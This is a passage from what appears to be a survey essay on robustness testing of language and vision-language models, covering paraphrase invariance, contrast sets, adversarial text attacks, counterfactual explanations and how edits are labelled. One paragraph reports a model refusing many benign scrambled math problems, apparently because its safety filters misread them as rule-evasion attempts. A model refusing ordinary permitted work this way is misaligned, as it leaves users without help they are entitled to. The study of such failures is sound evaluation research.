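*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) applies both kinds of edit to image captions. It tests models such as CLIP, which turn an image $I$ and a caption $c$ into lists of numbers and compute a similarity score $s(I, c)$. A good model gives a higher score to a caption that fits the image than to one that doesn't.

Lee kept each image fixed and edited its captions automatically. A paraphrase $c'$ might add "In this image" or put the sentence in the passive. A flip $c^\dagger$ replaced one word for an object, a colour or a number with another of the same type. The test has three measures, each averaged over the images and edits:

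$$\text{invariance error} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(I,c) - s(I,c')\big|$$

$$\text{sensitivity gap} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[s(I,c) - s(I,c^\dagger)\big]$$

$$\text{positive rate} = \Pr\big[s(I,c) > s(I,c^\dagger)\big]$$

The invariance error should be low and the other two measures high. A positive rate of 0.5 means the model ranks the original caption above the flipped one no more often than chance. Lee used 40,000 photographs with five captions each, which gave about 1.2 million paraphrases and 80,632 flips. The table shows results for six of the nine models.

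| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

SigLIP base did worse than the CLIP models on both kinds of edit. Paraphrases changed its scores more than theirs, and it preferred the wrong caption slightly more often than it preferred the original caption. Like the essay graders, it had low sensitivity to changes in meaning but was no more stable under paraphrase.

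Invariance error and the sensitivity gap both depend on how widely a model spreads its similarity scores. If one model's scores were all twice as far apart as another's, both measures would double, even though the two models would rank the captions the same way. For example, OpenCLIP's invariance error is twice that of EVA02-CLIP, but its sensitivity gap is also larger. The positive rate avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

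Lee suggests that the training method explains SigLIP's results. CLIP learns to rank the captions in a batch against each other, while SigLIP judges each pair of image and caption separately. The experiment did not vary the training method on its own, so it can't confirm this explanation. SigLIP's near-chance results are surprising because the same models are good at recognizing objects by comparing captions that name different objects. A mistake in preparing the text for these models would produce similar results, so the finding needs an independent check.

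The flips also need checking, because a program swapped the words without using the image. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat on a sofa, changing "a dog on a sofa" to "a cat on a sofa" produces another true caption. Lee does not report having people check how often this happened.

The models detected some changes more often than others. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption higher in 95% of object flips, 83% of colour flips and 66% of number flips. Results for text also vary with the edit. *NumPert* (2025) changed numbers in true claims to make them false and had models judge the new claims. In one setting, DeepSeek-R1-32B judged 82% of the original claims correctly, and its accuracy on the false versions ranged from 23% to 89%, depending on how the number had changed. A single overstability rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of edits.

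Lee also combined the two edits by paraphrasing a caption before flipping a word in it. CLIP ViT-B/16's positive rate fell from 0.87 to 0.75, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at 0.90. A change in style sometimes affected CLIP ViT-B/16 more than a contradiction of the image did.

### Rewording and newer models

Several recent studies test only edits that keep the label. The most recent models often do well when the edit is a true rewording. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 solved 97.7% of the original mathematics problems and 96.9% of the reworded ones. Among the open models listed, the largest drop was 9.6 percentage points, for a model with about 1.8 billion parameters.

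Even slighter edits can change small models' answers. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names in school mathematics problems or rewrote amounts such as "$5" as "5 dollars". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of 677 problems. Rewriting the amounts caused more of these errors than changing the names. The study does not report how many wrong answers became right, so these figures may be much larger than the net loss of accuracy.

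*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive voice. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and structural changes lowered it by an average of 1.6.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on grammatical structure, but some of the synonym substitutions changed more than surface vocabulary. In their example, the question asks about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". This replaces the theory's name with a description that a reader has to connect with it. Llama 3.3 70B made the substitutions, and Kostić and colleagues report no human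 check of their meaning.

Another of their results suggests that damaged terms explain part of the drop. On SQuAD, a reading test, the instructions were to leave the words of the correct answer unchanged in the passage. The average F1 score fell by similar amounts with the two kinds of rewording, 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with rearrangement. But the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, a model can find a SQuAD answer in the passage without knowing any technical terms.

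Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, but this doesn't necessarily show that they are less robust. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 25.7% on the original questions, about the level of guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. On SQuAD and on a test of clinical advice, larger models tended to lose less.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Examples include spelling every word backwards, mixing two problems letter by letter, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. For almost all the transformations, the prompt explained how to recover the original. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54% for the open models.

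These transformations keep the answer but add a decoding task, so a model can fail because it cannot decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% on the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Such failures are therefore weaker evidence of oversensitivity than a changed answer after an ordinary paraphrase.

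Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, mainly because it refused to answer many of the transformed problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules. A refusal counts as oversensitivity because the output changes while the correct answer stays the same. But it is not evidence of weak mathematics, so test results should list refusals separately from wrong answers.

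None of these studies can show that a model whose accuracy drops only slightly on reworded problems is responding to their meaning. Showing that would require pairing each reworded problem with a version edited so that the correct answer changes.

### Edits that destroy the answer

Some edits leave an item with no correct answer, or none that a reader could work out. Deleting most of a programming problem or removing the premise from a natural language inference item can do this. In Tramèr and colleagues' notation, the oracle returns the "garbage" value $\bot$ for such items. The best response is usually to point out the problem or ask for the missing information.

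Many tests do not let a model ask what the deleted text said. Ismailov and Asanova required every model to return a program, and a classifier with three labels has to choose one. Researchers then compare its choice with the original label, which no longer follows from the input. A high score means that the remaining text or the model's memory still contains cues to the original label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from natural language inference items, among other edits. Earlier work had found that people could not label many of the resulting items. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that a model kept:

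$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. On MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on the original items and had an $R$ of 63, so it still labelled about 68% of the items correctly without nouns. The table compares MNLI with ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model.

| Model | $R$ on MNLI without nouns | $R$ on ANLI without nouns |
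|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

All the models except Grok kept far more of their accuracy on MNLI. They might have memorized MNLI, which is old and widely copied, or the remaining words might still reveal the label. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" are more common in contradictions, and removing the nouns leaves those words in place.

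To decide between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. One group of 168 items imitated MNLI's style, and another of 148 avoided its known cues.

When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words like "not", the seven models tested did better on the items without the usual cues. Because the items were new, memorization cannot explain this pattern, but shortcuts can. The two groups of items also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one human label.

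Models that use these shortcuts may still understand the complete items, since accuracy was between 93% and 98% on the unedited new items without the usual cues. The edited items show that a model can score well on MNLI through inference or by using cues, and that an ordinary MNLI score cannot distinguish the two.

A model can also answer without the evidence because it has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the supporting passages from 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although the questions contained no useful cues about the answer. The models had probably already learned the biology. If so, the correct answers stayed the same after the passages were removed, and keeping the old answer was right.

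Adding a contradiction to a problem avoids this ambiguity, because keeping the old answer is then always a mistake. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* tested two small reasoning models on 164 competition problems with an added contradiction that people had verified. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of attempts without declining to answer.

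The paper also reports that, on olympiad problems, the added contradiction led to the label "spurious" in 43% of cases, while changes of wording rarely did. This estimate comes from only seven problems, but it suggests that many answers labelled spurious came from models that missed a contradiction and would have handled ordinary rewording.

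## Where the literature confuses the two

Researchers can grade a model's answer to an edited item only if they know whether the edit changed the correct answer. Some papers assume that it did or didn't without checking, and others use terms such as "adversarial", "counterfactual" or "label flip" without making clear which they mean. As a result, two papers can grade the same prediction differently.

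### Changed meanings, old labels

TextFooler, the synonym search by Jin and colleagues, is designed to fool a classifier without changing a text's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success.

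Few readers would take the second version as praise, so the edit probably changed the correct label. That would make it a contrast edit scored against the wrong label. In a contrast set, BERT's prediction would count as correct.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement that edits had preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Both are below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the original and edited texts were, and people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ.

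Both attacks estimate similarity of meaning from numerical representations of words. TextFooler accepted a substitute if its similarity to the original word was at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. Morris and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows results for BERT before and after these changes.

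| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The drop does not show that most of the original edits had wrong labels, because the judges rated meaning and not sentiment. Changing "thriller" to "comedy", for example, alters the meaning of a review without making it less favourable. The stricter thresholds also exclude some good synonyms. For the single sentences, removing only the word threshold raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

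An edit can also preserve a passage's meaning but change its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer. The label therefore has to be checked separately, even when raters judge that the meaning is unchanged.

Wrong labels make a model look more fragile than it is, and searching for edits that change its prediction can produce more of these labels. If a classifier follows sentiment well, the edits most likely to change its prediction are those that change the sentiment, so the search will tend to select edits that make the original label wrong. The same thing may have happened with Bartoldson and colleagues' robust image classifier, since more than a quarter of the perturbed images that fooled it no longer clearly showed the original object.

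Loose limits on meaning also distort comparisons between attacks. The success rate Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler was higher than the one originally published for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse synonyms. Its search did use far fewer queries, about 27 per text under the strict limits compared with about 4,400 for GeneticAttack.

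Training a model on such edits with the old labels may teach it to ignore changes in sentiment. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler edits to the single-sentence training data, and accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell slightly. Adding 825 edits from the stricter version raised it slightly. Neither set made the model significantly more robust to the attacks.

The best defence of loose constraints on edits is that an attacker may not care about preserving exact meaning. A spammer can replace half the words in a message if it still advertises the product. Morris and colleagues accept that some uses call for weaker constraints. But the spammer's edited message is still spam, so its original label is still correct. The defence does not cover edits that make the original label wrong.

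### How well can a model check the labels?

People can check each edit, but this is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. *Truth or Twist?* compared model judges with people on 45 edited texts. Even with the best choice of judge, the share of edits judged to change the label differed from people's by 22.78% on average. The paper concludes that a fully automatic process is not good enough.

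Requiring two judges to agree is a stricter method. *Decodability Is Not Validity* showed the judges both versions of a text in random order, without telling them which was the edit or what it was meant to change. It tested them on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews that people had already labelled. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the majority of people on 92% of pairs, about as often as one person agreed with the majority of the others. The other judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed on 77% to 84%.

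Before filtering, 83% of the pairs had the intended labels. Among the pairs that both judges accepted, 94% did, but the filter also removed half of the good edits. The 94% depends on the proportion of bad edits before filtering. If half of the edits had been bad, the same rejection rates would have left a set only about 76% correct. A search that selects for bad edits could easily produce a batch in which half are bad.

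The study also took edits of product reviews that both judges had accepted and planted errors in them. The original edits added or removed negation and were meant to leave the opinion unchanged, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". The table shows how often the judges accepted the edits after each type of error was planted, with 50 edits in each row.

| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B accepted | gpt-oss-120b accepted | Both accepted |
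|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges caught most reversed opinions, which are the errors that matter most for a sentiment label. They let through most changes to minor facts because the rules allowed them. These changes are harmless in a sentiment test, but in a reading test a minor fact may be the answer.

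Some accepted negation edits were wrong even though no errors had been planted in them. Two other language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated 12% to 22% of a sample as wrong, meaning that the edit had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. These figures are rough because the two models' ratings differed on about a quarter of the sample.

### Counterfactual explanations

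A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and offer it if the same person earned £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program looks for the closest input $x'$ that gets a different prediction:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

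This formula does not include the oracle $\mathcal{O}$, so the edit may or may not change the correct label. The table compares this kind of edit with the others.

| Edit | Correct label | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-set edit | Usually changes | Not consulted |
| Adversarial perturbation | Stays the same | Changes |
| Invariance-based adversarial example | Changes | Stays the same |
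| Counterfactual explanation | May change or stay the same | Changes |

The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion. Kaushik and colleagues used it for film reviews rewritten by crowd workers, which belong in the first row of the table, not the last.

Programs that look for adversarial perturbations solve almost the same problem as programs that look for counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They distinguished the two because research on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance and because perturbed images did not represent anything that could occur in the real world.

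Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Wachter and colleagues preferred distances that favour changing few features, but changing a single pixel can fool an image classifier without explaining anything. Perturbed images also occur in the real world, because people can print them and fool a classifier with photographs of the prints. Browne and Swift conclude that the two kinds of example are formally equivalent and differ only in what the features mean to people, who understand what a higher income is but learn nothing from the redness of one pixel.

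*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that the two differ even mathematically. If a classifier classifies every digit correctly, there is still a smallest change that turns its answer from 3 to 9, because at some point the image really becomes a 9. That change is a counterfactual explanation, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies an image.

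Freiesleben's definitions differ in two ways. A counterfactual $c$ must be the closest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. An adversarial example $a$ can be any input that satisfies

$$d(a, x) < \varepsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(a) \neq \mathcal{O}(a)$$

The last condition requires the model to be wrong about the edited input, and Freiesleben considers this the more important difference. If there are only two labels and the model was right about the pivot, the conditions also imply that the correct label has not changed. With three labels, the correct label may change too.

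The other difference is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example need not be. If a higher income alone would have secured the loan, an explanation that also changed the applicant's gender would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. An unnecessary change does no harm in an attack, as long as the attack works. Adversarial examples are therefore not simply a subclass of counterfactuals.

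Freiesleben also disputes Browne and Swift's view that the difference lies in the meaning of the features. An applicant might get the loan by falsely reporting two more pets, which is an attack even though the number of pets is a meaningful feature. Researchers have also found useful counterfactual explanations for images.

### When the two searches give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when counterfactual explanation methods and adversarial attacks return the same edit. Using a linear approximation of the model near the input, they compared Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method with two attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. If the methods aim for a score of zero and have suitable settings, all three take the shortest path to the decision boundary, which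 is the change of $(-1.2, -1.6)$ in the earlier example with two features. Wachter and colleagues' method balances reaching the target score against staying close to the original. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a positive weight for closeness at which the methods coincide, but under their own formula the edits become identical only as this weight approaches zero.

The second comparison is between two methods that use a generative model to keep the edited input realistic. They solve the same problem if they use the same generative model and the counterfactual method lets every feature change, even age.

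The similarity also held outside these exact conditions. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested neural networks that predicted people's income or made decisions about bail. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement. Average agreement was 0.92 to 0.97 between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks, and 0.98 to 1.00 between the two methods that use generative models. It was 0.63 to 0.74 when they compared a method from one group with a method from the other.

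These results show that the searches often find similar points, but they don't show that the model is wrong there. Any change from an unfavourable to a favourable prediction counted as a success in the experiments. If a person with more education and a better job really would earn more, the new prediction is correct, and the edit is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

The case for treating the two as equivalent is strongest when there is no independent correct answer. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the prediction determines what happens. Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label, so nobody can say whether the model has misclassified them. People can label film reviews and digits, so the distinction can and should be made for them.

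### What a label flip rate counts

Research on text often measures counterfactual edits by their "label flipping rate", a name that leaves unclear whose label flips. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses this measure for a method called iFlip. A language model edits a text to give it a new target label, and a second model, the one being explained, classifies the result. If the prediction is not the target label, the language model gets feedback, such as which words most influenced the prediction, and tries again. It stops as soon as the prediction matches.

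The rate is the share of texts for which the classifier $\mathcal{M}$ changes its prediction:

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(x_i) \neq \mathcal{M}(\tilde{x}_i)]$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$. On IMDb, one version of iFlip reached 100%, so BERT changed its prediction for every film review. This figure does not measure how many reviews changed from praise to criticism. It would also count a review where BERT switched to negative when "captivating" became "riveting". Measuring changes in the correct label would require replacing $\mathcal{M}$ with the oracle $\mathcal{O}$. The label flip rates from human annotators in *Truth or Twist?* have the same name but come much closer to measuring this.

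Wang and colleagues are right to count predictions when the goal is to explain a classifier, because an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged does not show what would change it. They also state their formula clearly. Counting predictions becomes a problem when researchers reuse the edits as training data, because the new labels must then be correct.

Wang and colleagues reused them this way. The table shows accuracy on edits people wrote to change the correct label. For iFlip, it gives the lowest and highest results across six kinds of feedback when the small model OLMo2-7B wrote the edits.

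| Training data | Film reviews | SNLI, edited premises | SNLI, edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items only | 50.09 | 33.43 | 33.85 |
| Originals and people's edits | 91.26 | 50.90 | 56.95 |
| Originals and iFlip's edits | 71.09 to 90.91 | 26.98 to 32.98 | 33.79 to 36.88 |

For film reviews, the best iFlip edits were almost as useful as human edits, which suggests that most of them really changed the sentiment. For SNLI premises, all six kinds of feedback gave lower accuracy than training on the original items alone. Wrong labels could explain this, but so could poor edits or edits that failed to change even the classifier's predictions, which were common on SNLI.

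In the user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles for how completely they explained the decision, how satisfying they were and how feasible the changes were. These ratings do not establish the edited articles' correct labels. Wang and colleagues could avoid the ambiguity by calling their measure a prediction flip rate.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang used the word "adversarial" for edits that keep the correct answer but exploit what they call overstability. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. They added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model then answered "Jeff Dean".

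To write such sentences, a program first replaced words in the question with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then invented an answer and combined it with the changed question to form a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. The program made the sort of edit that a contrast set uses, but the correct answer to the item stayed the same.

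The effect is oversensitivity, but Jia and Liang named the error after its cause, the model's failure to distinguish the sentence about Elway from the one about Dean. Their diagnosis fits the errors well, since the model took its answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures.

"Adversarial" describes an attempt to make a model fail, while "oversensitive" describes one way it can fail. Treating the terms as synonyms could lead to the wrong remedy, such as training a model to ignore small changes when it already confuses 37 with 38.

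Training on the distracting sentences did not solve the problem either. One model's F1 score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score was only 39.2. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

These results complicate Gardner and colleagues' claim, for which they cite Jia and Liang, that adversarial examples are "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The two tests differ in their effect on the correct answer, but both can expose a model's failure to notice differences in meaning. Both can also use model-agnostic edits. The version of Jia and Liang's test that adds a random sentence is as model-agnostic as a contrast set, although Jia and Liang designed it around a weakness they expected models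 to have. Even this version lowered the average F1 score of 16 models from 75.4 to 46.6.

Gardner and colleagues' claim is still a good guide to typical adversarial perturbations, and the word "almost" allows for exceptions. Jia and Liang's use of "adversarial" is also reasonable, because they wrote the sentences to confuse models and checked the answers carefully. In 100 failures by one model, they found only one added sentence that could be read as answering the question. People's F1 score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when a random sentence was added. It fell to 79.5 with the worst of up to five sentences, but much of that drop came from ordinary mistakes, which people have more chances to make in five attempts.

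### One word for every hard input

Some definitions of an adversarial example are broad enough to cover nearly every test that aims to make models fail. Morris and colleagues start with a broad definition, inputs "intentionally designed to fool deep learning models", and then propose a narrower one for text. The broad definition includes a synonym swap that keeps the label, an edit that changes it, and an ANLI hypothesis written from scratch.

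Jia and Liang define an adversary generally as a function that takes a passage, a question and its answer, and optionally a model, and returns a new version of the item. The new answer must be correct and the item must be close to the original, but the definition does not require an attempt to fool anyone. Someone writing a contrast set meets all these conditions. Jia and Liang also suggested looking for edits that change the meaning but not the model's output, a year before Jacobsen and colleagues published their work on excessive invariance.

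Newer work still uses "adversarial" broadly. Ismailov and Asanova changed words such as "max" to "min" in programming problems, and they recommend "minimal-edit adversaries (unit swaps, quantifier flips)" as a permanent test. These edits are meant to change the correct program, and the study did not find its edits by searching for the tested models' errors. They therefore meet neither part of the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation.

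A reader who expects adversarial edits to keep the correct answer could draw the opposite conclusion from the results. A model that writes the same program after a synonym swap has resisted the attack, but a model that does so after "max" becomes "min" has probably missed the change. Ismailov and Asanova list grading models on the changed problem as a next step.

The broad definition makes sense in security because an attacker who wants a payment system to fail will use whatever works, whether a misspelling the system should ignore or a change of currency it should notice. The word "adversarial" has also long covered edits that change the correct label, as in "invariance-based adversarial example". Restricting the word to one meaning would be hard now, so papers need to describe their edits as well as name them.

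### What a paper should report

A reader can tell these tests apart by how the edit affects the oracle label, who checked that effect, and whether a model guided the edit. The table lists all three for the main examples.

| Test | Effect on the correct label | Who checked | Did a model guide the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's film reviews | Meant to keep it | Morris and colleagues' judges, who rated meaning and not sentiment | Yes, the model under attack |
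| Jia and Liang, worst sentence | Keeps it | Crowd workers, and the authors on a sample | Yes, the model under attack |
| Jia and Liang, random sentence | Keeps it | Crowd workers | No |
| iFlip's training data | Meant to change it | No reported human check of the labels | Yes, the model being explained |
| Ismailov and Asanova's word flips | Meant to change it | Nobody | A language model wrote them, without seeing the tested models' answers |
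| IMDb contrast set | Changes it | Experts | No |

If a model guided the edits, the paper should name it and report how many attempts the search was allowed. A score on edits found after a thousand attempts against one model is not comparable with a score on edits that somebody wrote once.

The label check should cover the edits that the search selected, not just a random sample of everything it tried. Suppose a program tries 1,000 edits, and 20 of them change the correct label. A good classifier might change its prediction on all 20 and on only 10 of the others. About 98% of the edits in a random sample would be valid, but 20 of the 30 reported failures would be correct answers.
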